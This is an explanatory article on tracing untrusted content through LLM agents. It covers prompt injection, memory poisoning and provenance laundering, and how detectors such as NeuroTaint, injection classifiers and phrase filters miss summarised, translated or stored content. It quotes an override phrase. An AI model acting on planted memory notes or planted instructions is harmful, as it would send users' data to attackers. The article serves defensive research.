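# Detecting Untrusted Data After Paraphrase or Storage in the Memory of LLM Agents

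## What is untrusted data in an LLM agent, and how does it get lost from view?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. These actions can include searching the web, opening files, sending email, running code or paying an invoice. In the process, the agent reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as web pages, incoming mail and the output of other companies' tools. This text is *untrusted content*. Most of it is harmless, but any of it may come from an attacker, and the agent has no sure way to tell.

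Security engineers therefore want to know, before an agent takes any consequential action, whether untrusted content influenced it. This is manageable while the content keeps its original wording and stays in the conversation where the agent found it. But agents summarise, translate and take notes, and a note can stay in memory for months after the conversation ends. By then the original wording is gone, and the record of where the note came from is often gone too.

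### The agent loop and its memory

The model only turns text into text, and the agent's software runs it in a loop. On each pass, the software gives the model a *context*, a single text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model responds with a reply or with a call to a *tool*, such as a search engine or a mail program. If it calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, where each step consists of a tool, the arguments the model passed to it and the result.

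A *session* is one continuous conversation or task. When it ends, the software discards the context, and the agent keeps only what it has saved to *persistent memory*, which holds notes or records that it can read in later sessions. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot use persistent memory to keep a user's preferences, details of past projects and rules like "always respond formally". *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds two more kinds of entry, records of how past tasks went and reusable procedures. Procedures carry the most risk of the three kinds because the agent follows their steps.

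Some text may contain an instruction to store a particular sentence in memory, which the agent follows. More often the model decides what to keep, for instance because the operator has instructed it to save anything relevant, or because the session is ending and the software prompts it for a summary. In those cases the model chooses the words as well as the facts. Dash and colleagues class the end-of-session summary as compaction, a term that also covers the summaries an agent makes to shorten a long conversation and continue it. *Consolidation* is the narrower term for turning a session into memories.

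Stored text has no effect until it comes back into a context. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the context at any step as a function of the standing instructions, the session history, the current input, and whatever part of the persistent state the software has loaded. Some agents load certain memory files at the start of every session. Others search their memory and load only the entries that seem relevant to the request, so a planted note may go unused for a long time.

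### Sources, sinks and labels

A *source* is a tool call or channel through which untrusted content enters the agent. Web search and reading email are typical sources, and Cai and colleagues also count reading from memory, because a stored entry may derive from an outsider's text. A *sink* is an action with consequences, such as sending an email, running code or making a payment. One tool can be both a source and a sink. For example, a web request returns a page that a stranger wrote, and the requested address can carry private data out.

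*Prompt injection* is untrusted content that gets a model to follow instructions its user never gave. The standard example is an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's files. *Propagation* is a broader term for the movement of untrusted content, or its influence, from a source to a sink, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, an agent that reads about a rail strike and rebooks its user's journey is doing its job, but a stranger's text has still determined its action.

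A defender can track propagation by attaching *taint labels*, which mark data that comes from an untrusted source or is derived from one. Cai and colleagues define a label as holding an identifier, the source event and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The *provenance* of a piece of content is the wider record of where it came from and what it was derived from.

### Why tracking works in ordinary programs

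This problem is much older than language models. Software that accepts input from strangers, for example through a web form, can end up running part of that input as a command. Taint tracking is a standard way to catch this. A tracker marks the incoming data and follows the program one operation at a time. If any input to an operation is marked, the tracker marks the output too. Suppose a program copies a form field into a variable *a*, adds *b* to it and stores the sum in *c*. The mark passes from *a* to *c*, and if *c* later reaches a sink (a sensitive operation, such as running a command), the tracker raises an alarm. Trackers of this kind, such as TaintDroid for Android phones, follow data through memory locations, registers and the flow of values.

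The method works because data in an ordinary program moves through operations that the tracker can observe, each with known inputs and a known output. The tracker doesn't need to interpret the data, so a marked text keeps its mark even if the program compresses it, encrypts it or reverses its letters. Branches are harder to track because a marked value can determine which path the program takes without being copied, but an analyst can still inspect the if-statement in the code.

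A language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no structural line between instructions and data, and Dash and colleagues add that it cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from. It then computes each new word from the whole sequence. An engineer with access to the model could log all of that arithmetic. But every token in the context can contribute to every later token, so the old rule of marking whatever is computed from untrusted data would mark the entire output, and the log would not show whether one sentence on a web page affected one line of an email. When a model chooses between two tools, the choice happens inside its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so there is no if-statement to track.

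### Three ways to reach a sink

Cai and colleagues, who built a detector called NeuroTaint around the distinction, name three ways in which untrusted content reaches a sink.

In *explicit content propagation*, the source's meaning survives in the arguments of the action, though its wording may not. In one test case, an agent writes a research memo from web pages, one of which contains a hidden request to include a confidential patient note, reworded in an analyst's style. The finished memo describes the patient's diagnosis and treatment, but searching it for exact strings from the page finds nothing.

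In *implicit control influence*, untrusted content changes whether the agent acts or which action it takes, but the action's arguments contain nothing from the source. The definition compares the actual run with one in which the source's result is replaced by something neutral. If the action disappears or its arguments change, the source had influence. Clean cases are harder to find than this definition suggests. In the paper's own example, a poisoned search result diverts the agent to an outside server, but the same server address appears in both the search result and the agent's call. A purer case would be an agent that reads a false report of a supplier's bankruptcy and cancels a standing order, where the cancellation contains only the order number.

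The false report can influence the agent without containing an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a reviewing agent that scores a paper too generously because the paper contains self-praise. They would require that irrelevant additions not change the agent's decision, or *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*), where *J* is the decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the material the agent must read, and *δ* any addition that leaves the correct answer unchanged. This condition works well for self-praise, but it helps less when the added text looks like the information the task requires, because an agent that ignored such text could not do the task.

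*Asynchronous provenance reuse* means that the content goes into storage in one session and returns in another. Xie and colleagues divide the process into four stages: injection, when the content enters; persistence, when something derived from it stays in storage; incorporation, when the software loads that into a later context; and activation, when it changes what the agent does. The stored version may be worded differently from the original. Storage can also combine with either of the other routes, since a returning note may appear in an action's arguments or may only influence a decision. A defender may therefore have to trace untrusted content when none of its original wording remains and its source is not in the current session.

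### The supplier's new address

Suppose a purchasing agent with persistent memory is looking something up on a supplier's website for its user and reads that claims for late deliveries now go to a new email address. The supplier may have written that sentence, or someone who had broken into the site. At the end of the session, the agent's memory writer, a model call that turns the session into short notes, stores "User sends late-delivery claims to [new address]."

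On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks the agent to follow up on an order that has not arrived. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and emails the order record to the new address. If an attacker wrote the sentence, they now have the customer's name, the delivery details and the price.

The wording disappears on Monday, when the memory writer condenses the page. Of the supplier's sentence only the email address survives intact.

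The same step also removes the origin, which rewording alone does not require. The memory writer could have stored "The supplier's website gives a new address for late-delivery claims", which changes the wording but keeps the origin. Instead, the note it stored presents a stranger's statement as the user's usual practice. This is *provenance laundering*, rewriting that keeps untrusted content but makes it look as if a trusted party had supplied it. It matters on retrieval because, according to Dash and colleagues, agents treat their stored entries as trusted knowledge and current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

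The session is lost last, when the software discards Monday's context, including the web page. Thursday's log starts with a genuine request from the user, followed by a read from the user's own memory. A detector that sees only Thursday's log has no web page to compare with the email. A detector that still had Monday's page could match the address. That match would fail if the page had said only that claims go to the supplier's regional office, and the agent had then found the office in the user's own contact list. The page would still have determined the recipient, but no part of the address would have come from it.

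*CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) showed that a web page could write an attacker's text into the permanent memory of Microsoft's Copilot Personal when a user asked it to summarize the page. Varonis, a security firm, reported the flaw in December 2025, and the fix came on August 18, 2026. The firm has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it.

The known attempts on real users are mostly advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it. The companies placed the prompts in links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, that opened an assistant with the text already filled in. The company's text therefore appeared in the user's own input box, and its origin was lost before the model processed it. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success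 rate, and it notes that results varied between assistants and over time. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that security researchers, rather than criminals, were still the main people demonstrating the technique.

### How researchers score detection

A detector can miss a real case or raise a false alarm, and a single percentage doesn't show which kind of error occurred. The table shows counts calculated from the scores Cai and colleagues report for NeuroTaint on 400 test scenarios, half of which involve real propagation.

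| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content reached the sink (200) | 187 | 13 |
| It did not (200) | 16 | 184 |

*Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 187 of 200, or 0.935. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 187 of 203, or 0.921. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 16 of 200, or 8 percent. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here 0.928. F1 falls when either is low, but not always by much. A detector that raised an alarm on every one of these scenarios would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

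Precision also depends on how common propagation is. If only one flow in a hundred involved propagation, about 11 percent of the alarms from a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would be correct.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal, so it measures the attack rather than the detector. When an agent has memory, the rate depends heavily on when the test ends. Xie and colleagues ran 486 cross-session cases on agents built on five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, the planted content got into persistent state in 77.4 percent of attempts. Of those cases, 86.3 percent came back into a later context, and 64.6 percent of the cases that came back changed what the agent did. From end to end, 41.9 percent of attempts succeeded. A test that ended with the memory write would have reported a rate almost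 twice as high, and one that ended with the first session would have recorded no harm.

Success also depended heavily on the attacker's aim. Attempts to alter a fact the agent relied on succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for attempts to redirect its actions and 6.8 percent for attempts to change a preference. The supplier's new address involves all three, since it is a planted fact that redirects an action and is stored as a preference.

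## How can rewritten content be matched to its source?

The most direct way to find untrusted content in an action is to compare the text the agent read with the text it sent. Plagiarism checkers work this way, and so does most of NeuroTaint. For each sink call in an agent's log, NeuroTaint uses its stored graph of earlier steps to collect every source text connected to the call, including texts from past sessions, and compares each one with the call's arguments.

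Matching can miss a source that a model has rewritten so thoroughly that nothing recognisable is left. It can also link an action to a source that resembles it but played no part in causing it. NeuroTaint's results suggest that these false matches are the harder problem.

### Four comparisons, from cheap to expensive

Cai and colleagues run four comparisons in a fixed order and stop at the first match. In the formulas below, *S* is the source text and *A* is an argument of the sink call, such as the body of an email.

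In the *token stage*, NeuroTaint adds a random string κ, called a canary, to each text when a source tool returns it. The score σ₁ is 1 if κ appears in *A* and 0 otherwise. Such a string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so a match is about the strongest textual evidence that *A* draws on the source.

The *lexical stage* looks for shared wording. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of elements that two texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. ABCD and ACBAD, for example, share ABD. The score divides its length by the length of the shorter text:

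σ₂ = |LCS(*S*, *A*)| / min(|*S*|, |*A*|)

A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match. Cai and colleagues set the threshold this low because sink arguments tend to be short, and they reason that even a small overlap is informative in a short argument. They raise the threshold to 0.40 for string evidence in cases of implicit control influence.

The *embedding stage* compares meaning. A small language model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, and training has arranged these lists so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

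σ₃ = **e**(*S*) · **e**(*A*) / (‖**e**(*S*)‖ ‖**e**(*A*)‖)

The cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The threshold for a match is 0.60, or 0.85 for content that the agent retrieved from memory or a document store.

The *chunk stage* splits the source into chunks of *k* sentences, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and keeps the best score:

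σ₄ = maxᵢ cos(**e**(*c*ᵢ), **e**(*A*))

A match requires a chunk above the semantic threshold and a "coverage" of at least 0.10.

NeuroTaint runs the most precise comparisons, which also take the least computing, first, so easy cases end early. Searching for a string takes almost no computing and is almost never wrong, while embedding every chunk of a page takes the most computing and matches the most loosely. The causal test, which checks whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source, runs only if all four text comparisons find nothing, so it can't correct a mistaken text match.

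### The supplier's email, stage by stage

Suppose the supplier's page contained the sentence "Late-delivery claims now go to claims@supplier.example", and the graph still has Monday's page when the agent emails the order record on Thursday.

The token stage finds nothing, because the memory writer had no reason to copy NeuroTaint's random string into its note.

The email's recipient field contains only the address, and the whole address appears on the page, so the lexical stage gives a score of 1 whether the program counts words or characters. The cascade correctly raises an alarm and stops at this stage.

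In the harder version, the page mentions only a regional office and the address comes from the user's contact list, so the recipient field no longer shares any words with the page. The embedding stage then compares the page with the order record and could give a high score, because both are about the same supplier and its goods. But the score would be just as high if the agent had sent the record to the right office, so an alarm here would be correct only by chance.

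The chunk stage compares the single sentence about claims with the order record, which contains a name, a delivery date and a price. If the email also says that the order is late, it might match the record, but the email would say that anyway because of the user's request.

The stricter threshold of 0.85 applies here because the content came back through memory. Cai and colleagues don't explain this choice. A likely reason is that a memory search selects entries that resemble the request, so a retrieved note already bears some resemblance to the resulting action. The drawback is that the test is hardest to pass for content that has been rewritten the most.

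### Does a planted token survive a summary?

Cai and colleagues put the token at the end of the document, where truncation removes it first. They argue that this placement lets the token survive most summaries because summaries truncate the end of long documents, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Summaries that don't truncate are also likely to lose the token, since the model writes a shorter text about the content and a random string has no content to summarise.

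*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a misbehaving agent to its owner: plant a string in material the agent will read, then ask the model's vendor to search its logs for that string. The researchers recovered every string when nothing altered the text on the way. They also planted strings in web pages and ran the pages through the kinds of software that agents use to extract text. Rule-based extraction kept nearly all the strings in the best placements. Extraction by a language model kept fewer, though strings in each of the eight best placements, out of 30, still survived more than 60 percent of the time. Strings in visible body text and file names survived more often than strings in metadata.

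Those figures probably overstate how well NeuroTaint would do. In the experiment by Chocron and colleagues, the string only had to reach the model's input, whereas NeuroTaint's token has to pass through the model and appear in an email or a report, possibly after a memory writer has condensed it. Chocron and colleagues list summaries and compaction among the ordinary steps that can destroy an exact match.

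Repeating the hidden identifier within a document does not help much. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested four ways of hiding an identifier and found that a transformation either left it intact or destroyed every copy, so repetition could help only when someone copied out part of a document. Combining methods was more useful. One transformation destroyed all the encodings based on special symbols but left an encoding in the choice of words intact 98 percent of the time. Another destroyed the word-based encoding but left two of the symbol-based ones completely intact.

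So a token that turns up in a sink is excellent evidence, and a missing token is hardly evidence at all.

### Shared words, and words shared by chance

Ordinary rewriting makes copied text harder to find by searching for shared wording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) ran machine-paraphrased documents through two commercial plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan. Turnitin matched 31 to 74 percent of the text on average, depending on which of three tools had paraphrased it. PlagScan consistently failed to identify the copying in documents paraphrased by two of the tools.

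Two successive rewrites can remove every word shared with the source. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a confidential work note, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication". The first rewrite turns it into "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project", and the second into "Improved login security". If the program counts words and ignores capitals, the first rewrite scores 2/6, or 0.33, because two of its six words, "in" and "project", appear in the same order in the original. The second scores 0. A tracker that recognises the project by keyword would drop its label, although the last sentence still describes the same work.

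The lexical formula has a less obvious weakness, which shows up with two sentences that have nothing to do with each other:

- Rain closed the museum on Sunday
- Send the invoice to Maria

The two sentences share one word, "the". The shorter sentence has five words, so the score is 1/5, or 0.20, above the threshold of 0.15. If we count characters instead, including spaces, the longest common subsequence has 12 characters and the shorter sentence has 25, so the score is 0.48. The formula still fails if the shared characters must be contiguous, since "d the" with its trailing space gives 6/25, or 0.24.

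These sentences are not a special case. On average, two long random strings of equal length, made from only ten letters, share a subsequence at least 38 percent as long as either string. Dividing by the length of the shorter text makes false matches more likely when the other text is a long web page, because the characters of almost any short argument appear somewhere in the page in the right order. Even the supplier's single sentence about the new address can cause a false match. If the user's usual address for the supplier is orders@supplier.example, it scores 21/23, or 0.91, in characters against that sentence, though the agent took nothing from the page.

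Cai and colleagues do not say whether they count characters, words or tokens, but one of their examples suggests words. A model rewrites a seven-word instruction as a nine-word recommendation, keeping only an email address, and they report that the lexical stage does not flag the rewrite. Counting words gives a score of 1/7, or 0.14, just under the threshold, while counting characters would give 0.33 for the address alone, which is above it. But if the unit is the word, the formula as printed misses a real rewrite that carries an attacker's address. It also matches two unrelated sentences because both contain "the".

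The tested program cannot have followed the formula exactly, since it raised only one alarm on 140 ordinary scenarios in which a source and a sink appeared without any propagation. The code presumably includes some rule missing from the formula, such as ignoring common words or very short texts. Anyone rebuilding the detector from the paper would have to guess what that rule is.

### Rewrites, translations and long pages

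Embeddings are used to match rewrites that share no wording with the source, and they work best on a single paraphrase. Their limits come partly from the encoder. NeuroTaint uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which its Hugging Face model card, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes as meant for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, the encoder cuts off any input after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words.

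The only problem with long pages that Cai and colleagues mention is dilution, where the embedding of a whole page mixes the planted sentence with everything around it. As a rough model, suppose that a page's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, that these all have the same length, and that no two sentences are related. If the action repeats the meaning of one sentence exactly, its cosine with a page of *n* sentences is 1/√*n*. That is 0.58 for three sentences, already below the threshold, and 0.10 for a hundred. Sentences on a real page are usually related, so real scores fall more slowly. The default cut-off at 256 word pieces has a more abrupt effect, because a planted sentence halfway down a long page doesn't affect the page's embedding.

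The chunk stage deals with both problems by giving the planted sentence a chunk of its own, or nearly so. But it takes the highest of many scores, so accidental matches become more likely as the number of chunks grows. If each unrelated chunk had a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold and the chunks were independent, a page with 100 chunks would match by accident 63 percent of the time. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found the same tendency on a different task, using an encoder from the MiniLM family to compare user queries. Random pairs had an average cosine of about 0, but the median cosine between a query and its nearest neighbour in collections of 100,000 was 0.553, not far below NeuroTaint's 0.60.

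The coverage condition might be meant to limit such accidents, but Cai and colleagues do not define coverage or give a value for *k*. If coverage is the share of a page's chunks that match, one planted sentence on a page of 40 chunks has a coverage of 0.025. It would fail the condition, and the stage would miss the case it is meant to catch. If coverage is instead the share of the sink's text that the matching chunks account for, the condition is easier to meet.

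Translation is the least tested case. Cai and colleagues say that the embedding stage catches translated content, but the encoder's Hugging Face page, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists its language as English, and none of the benchmark's 13 scenario families is specifically about translation. If an agent reads a Polish web page and writes an English email, the two may share only names, numbers and addresses that can be compared. The obvious fix would be an encoder trained on many languages, but it would need its own thresholds.

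| Stage | Thorough rewrite | Translation | One bad sentence on a long page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Lost unless the model copies it | May survive as an untranslated code | Lost if software cuts off the end |
| Lexical | Often only names, numbers and addresses remain | The same, with almost no other overlap | Short arguments can match by chance |
| Embedding | Usually matches | Unreliable with an English encoder | Diluted, or past the cut-off |
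| Chunks | Usually matches | Unreliable with an English encoder | Isolates the sentence but adds chance matches |

Even when the embeddings of two texts match, their details may differ. *Project Alexandria* (2025) found that scientific abstracts with their words in random order often still scored as very similar to the originals. It concluded that cosine similarity cannot show whether particular facts or numbers agree. In the supplier example, the important detail is the recipient, but an email about a late delivery has much the same meaning whether it goes to the supplier or to a thief.

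### What the cascade caught

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built for this test, and sorted its 200 real cases of propagation by the kind of evidence a detector would need. Text comparison applies to 160 of the cases. The other 40 require the causal test, which caught 37 of them.

| Evidence needed | Cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted token | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
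| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 1.00 |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 | 0.88 |
| Several fragments of the source | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are less informative than they look. In the 15 token cases, the token reaches the sink by design. These cases therefore test whether a program can find a string, which was never in doubt, and don't measure how often a token reaches the sink. The 15 fragment cases involve content spread over several parts of a source, which differs from one bad sentence on a long page.

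The rows also group cases by the kind of evidence each one needs, not by the stage that flagged it, so a case in the "shared meaning" row could have matched on a surviving name or number. Cai and colleagues say that removing any stage would leave a measurable gap, but they cite the recall figures above as evidence and did not publish runs with one text stage switched off.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were in the "shared meaning" row. Seven of the ten were among the 42 cases where content was rewritten several times in a row (a 17 percent miss rate), and two were among the 30 where it crossed into another session or to another agent (7 percent). The remaining miss was one of three cases designed to sit close to the threshold. NeuroTaint thus missed content more often after repeated paraphrase than after storage.

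The benchmark may make stored content look easier to match to its source than it is. In the cross-session case that the paper describes in detail, an agent saves a financial forecast and writes a report from it three days later. The forecast and the report both contain the project's name and the exact revenue figure, so matching on wording would be enough. A memory without those details, such as "the outlook for this project is weaker than planned", would have been a harder test.

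### A shared topic is not a shared origin

NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 scenarios without propagation. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action had the same topic as the untrusted source but did not derive from it, and two of the other 186.

The overall precision of 0.921 therefore depends on how rare such scenarios are in the benchmark, where they make up 7 percent of the negatives. Suppose they made up half. NeuroTaint would flag all 100 of them and, at the rate of two in 186, about one of the other 100. With the same 187 correct alarms, precision would be

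187 / (187 + 100 + 1) ≈ 0.65

and the false positive rate would rise from 8 percent to about 51 percent. Recall would not change.

The sample has only 14 scenarios, and some may be close variants of one another because the benchmark builds them from shared templates. If they were independent, a detector that flagged fewer than about 81 percent of such cases would have less than a 5 percent chance of flagging all 14. The estimate of 0.65 is rough, but the weakness is unlikely to be due to chance.

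Half may not be an extreme assumption. An agent usually reads about a topic because its user asked about it, and then acts on the request. If a user dictates an email about a rail strike while the agent has a news page about the strike in its context, the email will resemble the page. A research assistant would rarely act on a different topic from its sources.

Another setting could have made the published false alarm rate lower than it would be in use. Cai and colleagues raised the semantic threshold to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies", without explaining the term. If it refers to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the detector was harder to trigger in the cases where an alarm would count as an error. An operator could not copy that setting without knowing beforehand which runs are harmless.

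Newspapers were rewriting other people's text long before language models. *Building and annotating a corpus for the study of journalistic text reuse* (2002) presents a collection of stories from the Press Association, the main British news agency, and newspaper stories about the same events, some rewritten from the agency's text and others written by the newspapers' own reporters. Human annotators classified 944 of the newspaper stories, judging 300 to be wholly derived from the agency's copy, 438 partly derived and 206 not derived (Clough, 2002). Stories can share details even when neither is derived from the other, since two reporters at the same trial will both write down the defendant's name, the charge and the sentence.

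A defender can measure how strongly a NeuroTaint alarm indicates that an action derives from a source by dividing the probability of an alarm when it does by the probability of an alarm when it doesn't. In TaintBench's "shared meaning" cases, the first probability is 75/85, or 0.88. In the 186 scenarios outside the topical group, the second is 2/186, or 0.011, so the ratio is about 82 and an alarm is strong evidence of derivation. In the scenarios with a shared topic, the second probability is 1, so the ratio is only 0.88. Once a defender knows that the source and the action share a topic, an alarm is therefore very little evidence either way.

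The comparison detects shared meaning, which two texts can have without one being derived from the other. They may answer the same question or rely on the same third source. The model may also have learned the fact in training, and NeuroTaint flagged one of the six scenarios built around that possibility.

### Why a different threshold doesn't fix this

Raising the threshold can remove false alarms without losing real matches only if derived texts score higher than texts that merely share a topic. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this argument about semantic caches in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. These caches save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

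Agents routinely produce such pairs. Repeated paraphrase lowers the score of text derived from the source, and a shared topic raises the score of text that isn't. Raising the threshold would clear some of the 14 false alarms but add to the ten semantic misses. Lowering it would recover some of the misses but flag more research assistants simply because their text shares the source's topic.

In caching, a small gain in precision can come with a large loss of recall. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a popular caching program on pairs of questions from the website Quora. At a cosine threshold of 0.70, precision was about 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increased precision to 0.97 but reduced recall to about 0.2, so the program missed about four out of five questions that it could have answered from storage. Security tools use the same kind of score, but they may need a different balance between precision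 and recall because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

Cai and colleagues did try other thresholds, changing one at a time over five nearby values, and found that F1 stayed fairly stable. But reducing topical false alarms could hardly have changed F1 much on their benchmark. A threshold that removed all 14 without missing anything new would have raised precision to 187/189, or 0.99, and F1 by only about 0.03.

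An operator cannot reuse a similarity threshold from one encoder with another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* also tested the encoder gte-base, which gave random pairs of queries an average cosine similarity between 0.69 and 0.76. With that encoder, NeuroTaint's threshold of 0.60 would match nearly everything an agent had read.

Better use of the embeddings can help only up to a point, because an embedding discards part of the text. Zhang and colleagues express this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *X* be the full texts, *Z* their embeddings and *Y* the fact to establish, which in their case is whether a stored answer suits a new question. Then

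*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*)

The last term measures the information the texts add about *Y* once the embeddings are known. When it is greater than zero, no method that uses only the embeddings can recover that information.

One defense against cache poisoning examines the text of the stored question. To poison a cache, an attacker has to combine a paraphrase of the victim's question with extra material that produces the wrong answer. The defense therefore deletes parts of the stored question and measures whether the rest becomes more similar to the new question. If it does, and the deleted part seems to have shaped the stored answer, the defense rejects the match. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, this blocked between 82.0 and 98.2 percent of poisoned entries, depending on the attack.

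That remedy works because the texts contain the missing information, but they may not contain the information needed to establish derivation. Suppose that the supplier's page and the user's contact list give the same address. The agent's email would be identical whichever source it used, so *I*(*Y*; *X*) is itself zero, where *Y* is now the origin of the address. Neither a better encoder nor a careful human reader could determine the origin from the texts. A defender would need a record of what the agent used, or a way to test what it would have done without the page.

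## Why do injection detectors miss content that has been summarised or stored?

An injection detector checks whether a single text, such as a web page, an email or a memory entry, contains a prompt injection. Unlike text comparison, it doesn't need both the text the agent read and the text it sent, so a defender could run it on a later note even after losing the original web page.

Most detectors look for text that resembles an instruction to a language model. They do not determine who wrote it. A user and an attacker can word an instruction identically, and an attacker can plant a false fact without giving any instruction. Consolidation makes detection harder because it often turns a command into a fact or a preference.

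### What the detectors examine

The detectors that need the least compute are small trained classifiers such as PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, each with about 86 million parameters. Developers train the classifier on labelled injections and harmless texts until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new text and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. It learns whatever wording distinguished the two groups in training, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions.

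PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model instead. It prompts the model to detect and locate any injection in an incoming text, then deletes that passage and gives the agent the rest. The version that Dash and colleagues tested ran on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as PIGuard has.

PromptSleuth uses a model to write short descriptions of the tasks in the agent's assigned job and in the incoming text, then looks for a task unrelated to the job. If a purchasing agent read a page about deliveries, the detector would notice a request to forward the user's files but miss a new address for late-delivery claims, because such claims are related to the agent's job.

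Detectors based on embedding drift use the cosine similarity described in the previous section to measure how far a new text or planned action has moved from the user's task or from earlier memories. They can catch a change of subject, but may miss the note about the supplier's address because it is still on topic.

AgentWatcher finds the passages in the context that most influenced the agent's action, then gives them to a model with a list of rules for what counts as an injection. The model has less text to check, but its classification still depends on how those passages are worded. In the Thursday example, the model would be given the note.

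An activation probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns in a model's activations accompany an injection. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and the probe takes them from one or more layers. Operators who rent a closed model can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

### From a command to a preference

Suppose the attacker had hidden a line on the supplier's page telling AI assistants to remember a new address for claims. A detector that read the page on Monday would have had a good chance of catching the line, because it gives an order to an assistant. The memory writer would then have stored "User sends late-delivery claims to [new address]," which contains no order and looks like any other record of a user's habits.

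The agent might have stored exactly the same note if the user had really dictated that rule. A detector that reads only the note would then give the planted and genuine versions the same score. Its recall on such notes equals its false positive rate, so if it blocks 90 percent of the planted ones, it also blocks 90 percent of the genuine ones.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any detector that reads only the text:

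recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

Here *P* is the distribution of planted texts and *Q* is the distribution of genuine ones. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Better training can bring a detector closer to the limit but not past it. Putting both groups of texts through the same memory writer can lower the limit but can't raise it.

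### Filtering the stored notes

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested what filters could still find after consolidation. In the first half of each scenario, a model consolidated the agent's observations into memories. In the second, the agent retrieved a memory and could take a risky action, such as making a payment. An attack succeeded if a memory derived from outside content led to an action the user had not authorised. They also included actions the user had confirmed, to measure how often a filter blocked legitimate ones.

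The table shows results for memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, converted from rates to counts. The adaptive set uses more evasive attacks, such as referring to a target indirectly or splitting the content into parts.

| Filter on the stored text | Standard set: attacks that succeeded | Standard set: legitimate actions blocked | Adaptive set: attacks that succeeded | Adaptive set: legitimate actions blocked |
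|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 12 |
| Prompt filter | 28 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 12 |
| Content filter | 6 of 30 | 6 of 12 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 12 |
| Action-target filter | 22 of 30 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 30 | 12 of 12 |
| Confirmation filter | 12 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 12 |

The prompt filter left attack success at 0.933, the same as with no defence. The content filter cut it to 0.200 on the standard set, but blocked half of the legitimate actions and had no effect on the adaptive set. The confirmation filter, which blocks risky text unless it contains a phrase such as "user-confirmed", did well on the adaptive set but blocked every legitimate action on the standard set.

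These filters are much simpler than their names suggest. The prompt filter is a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the content filter is a list of patterns that includes web addresses and words about payments or passwords. The results show that the notes didn't contain the listed phrases, but not how a trained classifier such as PIGuard would have performed.

The same phrase list did better on text that no model had rewritten. In another test, Xu and colleagues stored 3,680 web pages as memories without rewriting them, and the prompt filter stopped 39 percent of attacks and blocked 1.5 percent of legitimate actions. One would expect the filter to do better on text that hasn't been rewritten, but the two tests used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

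The researchers also tried inferring each memory's origin from its wording. On scenarios built from 726 recorded agent runs, a strict version that required evidence of the user's confirmation blocked every legitimate action. A permissive version that accepted what looked like user history let 98.4 percent of attacks through. Their own defence, a gate called PPMF, therefore ignores the wording and relies on the platform's record of each memory's source.

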